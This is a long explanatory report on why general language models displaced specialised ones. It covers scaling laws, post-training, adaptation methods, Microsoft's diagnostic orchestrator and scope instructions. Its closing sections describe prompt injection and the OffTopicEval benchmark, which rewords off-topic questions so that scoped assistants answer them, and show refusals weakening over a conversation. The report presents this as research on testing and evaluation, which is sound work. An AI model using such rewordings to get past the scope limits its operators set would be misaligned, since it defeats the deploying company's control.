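The results were uneven. On a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, which matched or beat three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. However, its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered only about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly. Its translations from French were also poor, but it was surprising that it could translate at all, because the team had filtered out pages in other languages and later found only about ten megabytes of French in the data. Some of that French appeared beside its English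 translation in ordinary English pages, so the training data included examples of translation that no one had deliberately added.

Larger versions of GPT-2 did better than smaller ones, and even the largest had not learned all it could from the data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what more size would bring. They trained many networks, from under a thousand weights to 1.5 billion, on varying amounts of text. The loss fell smoothly as the networks, the data or the computing power grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. If developers spent their computing power *C* as efficiently as possible, the loss followed

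*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). The network's exact shape, such as its number of layers, mattered much less.

Although ten times the cost bought only an 11% improvement, a company could now estimate the loss of a very large model from experiments with small ones, which made the investment less risky. The law did not predict which skills the lower loss would bring, and the guidance drawn from it on how to spend the money needed correcting. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers should increase the data in proportion to the size of the network. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed a model with 280 billion weights trained with the same computing power on less text. Drexler's later case for specialised models rests on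 this relation between size and data.

Brown, Mann and colleagues made the next large jump with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports training it on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. The researchers tested it with only a description of the task in its prompt, with one worked example added, and with as many examples as would fit, usually between ten and a hundred. Its weights didn't change during these tests, and it read the examples as more text before predicting what came next.

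Including examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 a great deal. On the usual 100-point scale for translation quality, its French-to-English score rose from 21 with no examples to 39 with many. Its accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 34% to about 80%, although it still reached only 9% with five-digit numbers. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in the test and found only 17, so GPT-3 had learned more than a list of answers.

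Next-token training teaches a model to learn from examples. Brown and colleagues' explanation was that many documents repeat a task. A vocabulary list gives one French word after another with its translation, and a page of exercises may do the same with sums and their answers. A model that recognises the pattern after a few lines will predict the remaining lines better, so training rewards it for picking up tasks as it reads.

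### Why the breadth came from the data

Next-token prediction is much older than GPT-2. Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess successive letters of English text. Speech-recognition systems later predicted words using counts of short word sequences, but these counts could not represent much of what makes text predictable. Large neural networks removed that limit, and the scaling laws showed how much their predictions improved with more computing power.

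Even a powerful network will have narrow abilities if its training data are narrow. Chess is a clear example. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that each move can be treated as a token and a complete game as a sentence. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the move records of millions of games. Nobody gave the models the rules, yet they learned to play reasonable chess, and almost all their moves were legal. Karvonen found that the networks contained representations of where the pieces stood and how skilled the players were. Both help predict the next move, since a beginner's move differs from a master's. But the models could only continue chess games.

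The DNA model Evo 2 also learned by predicting the next item in a sequence. It can help estimate whether a mutation is harmful, but it cannot explain its estimate in English or write a letter to a patient. It had the same training objective as GPT-3 but is narrower because it was trained to predict DNA rather than text. People use written language to argue, teach, calculate, translate, give instructions and write programs, so a model trained on a broad range of text has to predict all of these.

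General models can also learn some of a specialist's subject. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested whether Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, could predict the next amino acid in a protein. With plenty of reasoning, the model was right 41.2% of the time on real proteins and 11.8% on shuffled ones, so it must have used some regularity in real proteins beyond how common each amino acid is. Its training text probably contained protein sequences and biologists' discussions of them, though the test did not trace the source of this ability.

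Google's BERT, from 2018, also suggests that data matter more to breadth than next-word prediction does. BERT learned to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. It too became the starting point for many different applications, although it was much less suited to writing text.

Some of the gains in efficiency have also come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's publicly known method of building a model, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's public training data. By their estimate, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were small, their tests were fairly easy, and they measured efficiency rather than breadth. Still, improving a training corpus changes more than its size. Broad training can also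 matter for narrow skills, and Michaud and colleagues describe a case in which a network needed it to learn one.

### What instruction training and reinforcement learning added

A base model can have an ability that is hard to use. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. GPT-3's early users had to write their requests as the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they wanted.

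Ouyang, Wu and colleagues dealt with this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce answers that the second network scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The additional training mainly made existing abilities accessible, and even for the largest version it took less than 2% of the computing power used for pretraining.

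From 2024, developers applied reinforcement learning on a larger scale to problems whose answers a program could check, especially in mathematics and coding. The model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, and training strengthens the kinds of working that end in correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that applying this method directly to a base model raised the model's accuracy on a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians from 15.6% to 71.0%.

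A simpler experiment suggests why reinforcement learning works so well after pretraining. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small networks to determine whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. Most training texts gave only the answer, but a few worked through the string step by step. Next-token prediction taught the networks to imitate this mixture, so they rarely worked step by step. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, which made step-by-step solutions more common, and the networks then learned the task quickly.

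According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. This describes the first instruction-following models well. But it understates the role of reinforcement learning if that training leads a model to write long chains of reasoning that the base model would almost never have produced. In that case, it is hard to distinguish gaining a skill from gaining access to it.

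### The loss record up to November 2026

While reasoning models were improving, outsiders could not easily tell whether pretraining was improving too, because companies had mostly stopped publishing their models' losses. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on the same body of its own code, which it kept out of their training data.

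The summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are nats per token, as in the formula above, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean, or *e* to the power of minus the loss) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The models' abilities differ much more than these probabilities do, partly because the average includes many easy tokens and the later models also had far more training after pretraining.

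In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years before. On this measure, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

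The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. OpenAI concedes that its held-out data are limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but he notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its figures may not allow for the change. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress made in the years when the curve looks flat.

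Even if the bend is real, the new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the bend mostly reflects a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and its unused computing power together. This explanation for a sudden drop is plausible, and if it is right, the rate since February is a poor guide to the next few years. Pachocki is more optimistic. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

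Nobody can reliably predict which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. Scaling laws have had this limitation from the beginning, and Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss also doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights are public. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on a combined index of capabilities still rose at 52% of the rate for the best public models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He doubts how well this carries over to the leading companies' private models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress would have continued without any improvement in next-token prediction.

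### Where the objective still affects performance

A model trained to predict likely text may struggle when the right answer is unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item from those before it.) They compared the problem to back pain, which people suffer partly because their spines evolved for walking on four legs.

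Most of the tasks had a fixed procedure, so the likelihood of the answer should not have mattered. One task was to decode a message by shifting every letter back a set number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not.

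GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" perfectly with a shift of 13, the version people commonly use online. With a shift of 12, it gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the best answer depends on how well it fits the coded message and how likely it was to begin with. Perfect decoding would leave only one answer that fits, but when the model's decoding is uncertain, several answers remain possible and the more ordinary sentence has an advantage.

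They claimed only that improbable cases are harder for such models, not that they are impossible. Training for reasoning soon made many of these cases much easier. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better than earlier models on uncommon versions of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. Improbable cases were still harder for it, though. Its accuracy at decoding ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. It scored almost perfectly on both versions of the acronym task but used more tokens on the uncommon one.

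GPT-4 and o1 are now old, so these scores don't show how well current models decode messages. More recent experiments have found related weaknesses. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models 500 well-known positions, 500 reached by random moves, and 500 with pieces scattered in ways that would almost never occur in a game. Without much reasoning, the models' play in the scattered positions fell to about the level of random moves. Strange positions are hard for people too, but the models also made many more illegal moves in them, even though the rules were the same in every position. The newest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, ran at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning helped GPT-5, but each extra token helped less in unfamiliar positions.

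The effect is smaller in ordinary reading. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, so that the questions required the same reasoning about unfamiliar things. All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one available solely through its developer, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. Familiar material made the models' reasoning more reliable. They were not simply reciting what they remembered, because they seldom answered questions about the invented versions with the answer that was right for the real passage.

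Neither experiment tested the strongest models of late 2026 at full effort, and those models' results in mathematics show that being trained to predict the next token does not limit a model to familiar problems. The remaining effect is better understood as uneven performance, since a model can be excellent at a task and still make more mistakes on a rare version of it. This matters to a company whose narrow use involves unusual codes, formats or names.

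## Why are most applications now built from general models?

A company that wants AI for a single job involving language now usually adapts a general model, because the developer has already paid for the expensive initial training. Kerry and Mishra cite a McKinsey survey in which the gap between the share of companies using any kind of AI and the share using generative AI fell from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 a year later. They conclude that generative tools are taking over work that specialised systems used to do, such as detecting fraud and analysing medical images. The survey is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a company can buy a chatbot and keep its old fraud detector.

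### Five ways to adapt a general model

The cheapest method is to write a system prompt, which for the bank's chatbot might be "You help customers choose and open an account". The prompt influences everything the model writes afterward but doesn't change its weights, so the bank can restore the original assistant by deleting the prompt, and other companies can use the same copy of the model at the same time with different prompts.

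A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, and the model's training data doesn't include this week's interest rates. Retrieval deals with both problems. The bank splits its documents into passages, and a second, smaller network turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks about savings rates, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and copies them into the prompt. The model can then answer from those passages instead of from memory. When rates change, the bank can update the document without retraining anything. Retrieval doesn't improve the model's ability to understand what it reads, and if the search returns last year's rates, the model will probably quote them.

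Tools let the model act as well as read. The developer describes some functions in the prompt, such as one that looks up a balance, along with a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as more text. The weights do not change here either, but a bank's chatbot with permission to transfer money can do harm that the same model could not do without it. The bank can set limits in the ordinary software, such as refusing any transfer above a certain sum, whatever the model writes.

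In orchestration, a program calls a model several times and passes results from one call to the next. One call might classify the customer's request, another might draft an answer, and another might check the draft against the bank's rules. The calls can go to a single model with different prompts or to several models. The developer designs the procedure, including what information each call receives and when the work is finished, but every call runs on weights that somebody else trained.

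None of these methods requires access to the weights, which matters because the leading companies mostly sell the use of their models and keep the weights private. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and in its simplest form it can adjust all of them. That takes a lot of computer memory and leaves the bank with a full-sized copy of the model for each job.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced a much cheaper version in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. If both lists have 4,096 entries, the matrix *W* holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Instead of adjusting these, the developer trains two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the adapted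 model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Each thin matrix has 32,768 entries, so the developer trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of 16.8 million. *A* condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 8, which is the rank of the correction, and *B* spreads those 8 over the 4,096 outputs. So the correction can respond to only eight features of its input, although training determines which eight. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

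When Hu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, the file a developer had to keep for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The saving grows with the number of customers. If 500 businesses each wanted their own version of the matrix above, 500 full copies would hold 8.4 billion numbers, while one shared original and 500 corrections would hold about 50 million.

The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much the model changes. The product *BA* is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so adding it can alter every weight in the matrix. Fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves on tasks the developer was not thinking about.

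### Why sharing a model is cheaper

The retrospective on Drexler's report that criticised him for neglecting foundation models rests on an argument about cost, which its author illustrates with invented figures. Suppose that automating any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable task first and work slowly down the list. Now suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and that adapting it to any one task costs another $1 billion. For *n* tasks, the two approaches cost

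separate models: $1,000 billion × *n*

shared model: $999 billion + $1 billion × *n*

Separate models and a shared model cost the same for a single task, but for a hundred tasks the separate models cost $100 trillion and the shared model about $1.1 trillion. The argument doesn't depend on these exact figures. It holds whenever most of the cost of doing a task well goes on abilities that other tasks also need. For example, reading a customer's letter, a contract and a medical record all require a command of language, which a developer pays for only once with a shared model.

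The author also concluded that automation might arrive suddenly. Under the first assumption it spreads gradually, but under the second, a world with almost nothing automated could soon become one with almost everything automated. The author softened this by adding that generality comes in degrees, since GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2 and GPT-4 more general than GPT-3. The example also leaves out much of the practical work of adaptation. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system has to test it on its own patients, connect it to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better base model does little to reduce that work.

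The other conclusion was that a few firms would supply the whole economy, because hardly anyone else can afford the fixed cost. The author expected a developer with a hundredth of the leader's resources to win almost none of the market. That prediction seems too strong for jobs a weaker model does well enough. Kerry and Mishra point to Meta's Llama 3 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral, open models that businesses can tune for their own use.

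By the same argument, specialised models should remain in use, because a large general model costs a company more than a small one for every request. The author therefore expected developers to fine-tune a general model for a job and then compress it as far as the job allows. A model that does a chief executive's work might need all its breadth, while a translation model could lose much of it.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

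The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows how far developers can get without training a model. Microsoft presents it as a step towards superhuman medicine, and King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it could solve up to 85% of some notoriously hard cases. Yet it contains no medical model and can turn any language model into what King and Nori call a "virtual panel of clinicians".

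*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The system being tested starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the published case doesn't include the requested information, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the question was off track. The system pays a notional $300 for each visit and an American hospital's listed price for each test.

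In MAI-DxO, a single general model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel chooses its next step. Nori and colleagues developed the instructions for this panel mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then gave them to other models. The best results in the 2025 paper came from o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

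| Set-up, all using o3 | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a further panel choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 therefore achieved most of the accuracy with only a short prompt from Microsoft describing how to ask questions and order tests. The single panel's gain over o3 alone was not statistically significant, although the gain from combining several panels was. The panel's clearest benefit was saving money, since with a budget it matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. Changing the model made a larger difference to accuracy. GPT-4o, an earlier general model from OpenAI, solved 49.3% of the cases with the same short prompt, so replacing it with o3 added 29 percentage points.

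One case shows what the panel did contribute. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused too narrowly on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in a hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795. Both set-ups had the same medical knowledge, but the instructions changed how the model used it. Nori and colleagues suspect that a model prepared for general use has tendencies that are poorly suited to diagnosis, and that the assigned roles override them.

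Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system got 83% of the 304 cases right, while physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a new set of more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, and Microsoft did not test specialists or teams, who would normally handle cases as difficult as those 304.

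The models were again general ones. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) gives results for three of them on the difficult cases:

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

The headline figure of 83% matches GPT-5's result. Begeek concludes that the underlying model matters more than the orchestration, and GPT-5 alone did beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with the whole panel. But GPT-5.5, the newer model, did worse than GPT-5 with a simple prompt and gained about 15 points from the panel. An organisation that only swapped in the latest model would have lost accuracy. On the emergency cases, the panel barely improved results with either model.

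There are reasons for caution about all these scores. The cases in the 2025 paper appeared between 2017 and 2025, so some may have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues set aside the latest 56 cases, most of them published after the tested models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on those. This is less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. The original exercise included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will receive their normal care and also talk to the system.

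Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to breadth. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors become either generalists or specialists, whereas a leading language model has much of a generalist's range and a specialist's depth. This fits poorly with Suleyman's case for domain-specific superintelligence, because only the prompts and the surrounding software confine MAI-DxO to medicine.

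Microsoft may come to rely less on models built by others. It is working with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, on a frontier model for healthcare, using clinical records with the patients' identities removed. The partners want the model to support the "broadest scope of clinical reasoning", so it would be more specialised than GPT-5 but much broader than a program that reads X-rays.

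### What derivatives inherit

Sharing a model brings savings, but the products built on it can inherit its flaws, which the retrospective predicted would spread throughout the economy. A bank, a hospital and a law firm might buy products from different suppliers and find that all three misread the same kind of sentence. If the models were trained separately, such a failure would be more likely to affect only one product.

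In MAI-DxO, one model plays both the doctor who proposes a diagnosis and the doctor who looks for counter-evidence, so both have the same gaps in knowledge. A change of role can still correct a hasty judgement, as in the hand sanitiser case, when the model has the relevant knowledge but has failed to use it. Because MAI-DxO works with many models, a hospital could replace one that turned out to have a serious flaw.

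However, choosing models built from different base models may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of many models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design erred together more often, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. This is most likely because developers train on similar text with similar methods, and sharing a base model is an extreme case of that similarity.

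The retrospective suggests that centralisation might have a compensating advantage, because a few developers are easier to control than thousands. A developer that fixes its model can improve every product that calls the model over the internet, but not products built on copies that companies have already downloaded and fine-tuned. The fix can also disrupt products whose prompts relied on the old behaviour, which is one reason businesses often stay with an old version.

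### General models against specialists

If general models were better at everything, cost would be the only reason to build specialised ones. Some of the strongest evidence that they can be better comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI's researchers trained o1 further on programming and designed a strategy by hand for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. The strategy divided each problem into parts, generated thousands of programs for each part and used rules to choose which 50 to submit. This system scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. The researchers later gave the same problems to o3, without a strategy designed for the contest. Under the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored about 396 points, well above the threshold for a gold medal. It had also learned by itself to check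 its faster program against a slow but simple one that it wrote for the purpose.

The comparison was uneven because o3 was a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning. On the programming site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673 and the specialised system 2214, so specialising had helped a great deal, but o3 reached 2724. The researchers' hand-made additions were useful until the next general model arrived, and a company deciding whether to spend a year on a specialised system has to consider that the same could happen to its own.

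Weather forecasting is a clear exception. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, learned from 39 years of global records of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. It uses two recent states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast ten days. It does not process language. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a newer DeepMind model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. A chatbot can explain such a forecast but is poorly suited to computing one. A specialized model fits the task because the input is millions of measurements on a grid, there are decades of past weather to learn from, and predictions can soon be checked against the actual weather. AlphaFold had similar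 advantages with protein structures, since laboratories had already determined many of them by experiment.

Kerry and Mishra also list driving among the fields where most systems use specialised models. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the driverless-car company Waymo instead built an experimental driving model on Google's general model Gemini. It took in camera images and wrote out the car's future path as text. It planned routes well on standard tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time, could not use the car's laser and radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power for a system that must react at once. These engineering limits may well recede, but broad knowledge of the world does not remove them.

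Protein design lies between the two. OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reported that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found signs that proteins based on the designs attached to all five intended targets, and OpenAI put the share of designs that bound at 11% (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026). Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, but the general model had taken over much of the reasoning and used them largely as tools.

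Some researchers think specialist models should take over more of the reasoning as well. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out exact rules and concepts. For other fields, they propose first writing the concepts down, for example as a network of facts about which drugs act on which enzymes, then generating exercises from the network and training a small model on them. Many such models would work together under a coordinator, as in Drexler's later proposal. Like Suleyman, Belova and colleagues call the result domain-specific superintelligence, but they mean small models that can run on a phone.

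Microsoft's results count against the first step of this argument. Diagnosis lacks the exact rules of mathematics, yet GPT-5 solved nearly four-fifths of the difficult cases with little more than instructions for ordering tests. Belova and colleagues could correctly reply that o3 often ordered sensible but uninformative tests, which is a failure of reasoning, but the remedy was a better procedure for the same general model.

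Some evidence suggests that a small medical model can compete with general models. *DxDirector* describes a medical model with 7 billion weights that correctly diagnosed 36.2% of 22,901 rare-disease cases, compared with 33.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 32.1% for DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger. Medical training did not guarantee a good result, since MedFound, a medical model with 176 billion weights, diagnosed only 24.0% correctly. The general models in the comparison are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how the small model would compare with current ones.

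Belova and colleagues make a stronger case about cost. Training happens once, but a popular product answers requests all day, and reasoning models use far more computation on each answer. This matters more for some jobs than others. Running o3 for MAI-DxO cost about $0.15 per case, compared with thousands of dollars for medical tests, so a hospital would have no reason to choose a weaker model to save on computing. But a bank that answers millions of routine questions could recover $50,000 spent on tuning and testing a small model after ten million answers, if the model saves half a cent on each.

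Such a bank would probably still begin with a large model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually larger, one. DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the help of R1. One with 7 billion weights scored 55.5% on the mathematics competition they had used to test R1, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. They had built it from a mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba had derived from a general one.

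## Does an instruction to stay on task keep a general model to that task?

A company can tell a large model to stay on task instead of training a small one of its own. A bank, for example, might add "Answer only questions about our accounts and loans" to its chatbot's system prompt. Scoping means getting a general model to answer only the requests that fit its assigned purpose. It can fail if the chatbot still answers unrelated questions, or if it refuses some about accounts and loans.

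When a customer types a question, the bank's software joins the system prompt and the question into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. If the customer asks about Roman history, the system prompt's sentence about accounts and loans makes a polite refusal more likely, but the model can still answer because a prompt doesn't change its weights. Whether the model follows the instruction depends on everything else in the sequence, including what the customer writes.

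Many applications built on language models process instructions and data together, so a model may follow text that it was only supposed to read, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection* explains. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this weakness to one in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Callers could operate the network by whistling into the phone, until AT&T moved the signals to a separate channel. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, but this only makes the model more likely to follow it.

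### OffTopicEval

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow instructions to stay on task. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank and one for a human resources department. Each prompt described the assistant's role, listed what it should and should not answer, and included rules for resisting manipulation, a standard refusal and some examples. Careless instructions were therefore unlikely to cause any failures. The team tested the prompts on 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

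In each language, an assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 that did not. The off-topic questions were harmless factual ones from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. The team asked each one in its plain form and again reworded to look relevant.

In English, the twelve models in the main comparison failed to refuse, on average, about 30% of the plain off-topic questions and about 74% of the reworded ones. The lower figures in the paper's introduction, 12% and 71%, come from only three of the larger models. Those three failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and about 83% of the reworded ones. The 71 is the percentage-point drop in their refusal rate when the questions were reworded.

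Lei and colleagues combine both kinds of failure in a score that they call operational safety. If *A* is the percentage of relevant questions that the assistant accepts and *R* is the average of its two refusal rates, the score is their harmonic mean:

*S* = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen-3 235B, accepted 99.05% of relevant questions (*A*). It refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70% of the reworded ones, which gives an average (*R*) of 64.01. Its score, the harmonic mean of *A* and *R*, is 77.77. An ordinary average would be 81.53, but the harmonic mean gives more weight to the smaller number. An assistant that answered everything or refused everything would score zero.

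Assistants that behave very differently can get similar scores. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored highest of the twelve, at 79.96. It refused 76% of the reworded questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer, so a bank might well prefer Qwen's mistakes.

The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, did much better:

| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded questions refused | Score |
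|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |

So a general model can follow a scope instruction very reliably, at least on this test. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current ones would fail. By altering the request further, Lei and colleagues still got even the top-scoring ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside their assigned jobs. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed the usual pattern, answering nearly all the plain off-topic questions but refusing most of the reworded ones.

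Reasoning had mixed effects on whether models stayed on task. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with reasoning mode on and off, and five refused fewer plain off-topic questions with it on. The 32-billion-weight version's refusal rate fell from 97% to 38%. The researchers suspect that a model reasoning at length is more likely to find a justification for answering. But the 30-billion-weight version's refusal rate rose from 82% to 99.5% on plain questions and from 24% to 93% on reworded ones.

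One failure also made others more likely. In a follow-up with the human resources assistant, the team first asked a reworded off-topic question that the model was known to answer, then asked other off-topic questions in the same conversation. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B had refused 99.6% of plain questions when each began a new conversation, but it refused only 53% after answering the first question. Its refusals of reworded questions fell from 69% to 3%. The earlier off-topic answer probably made another one a more natural continuation of the conversation. Some models refused plain questions more often than Llama did in this follow-up, and Mistral's still refused 99% of them.

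### What restating the instruction changes

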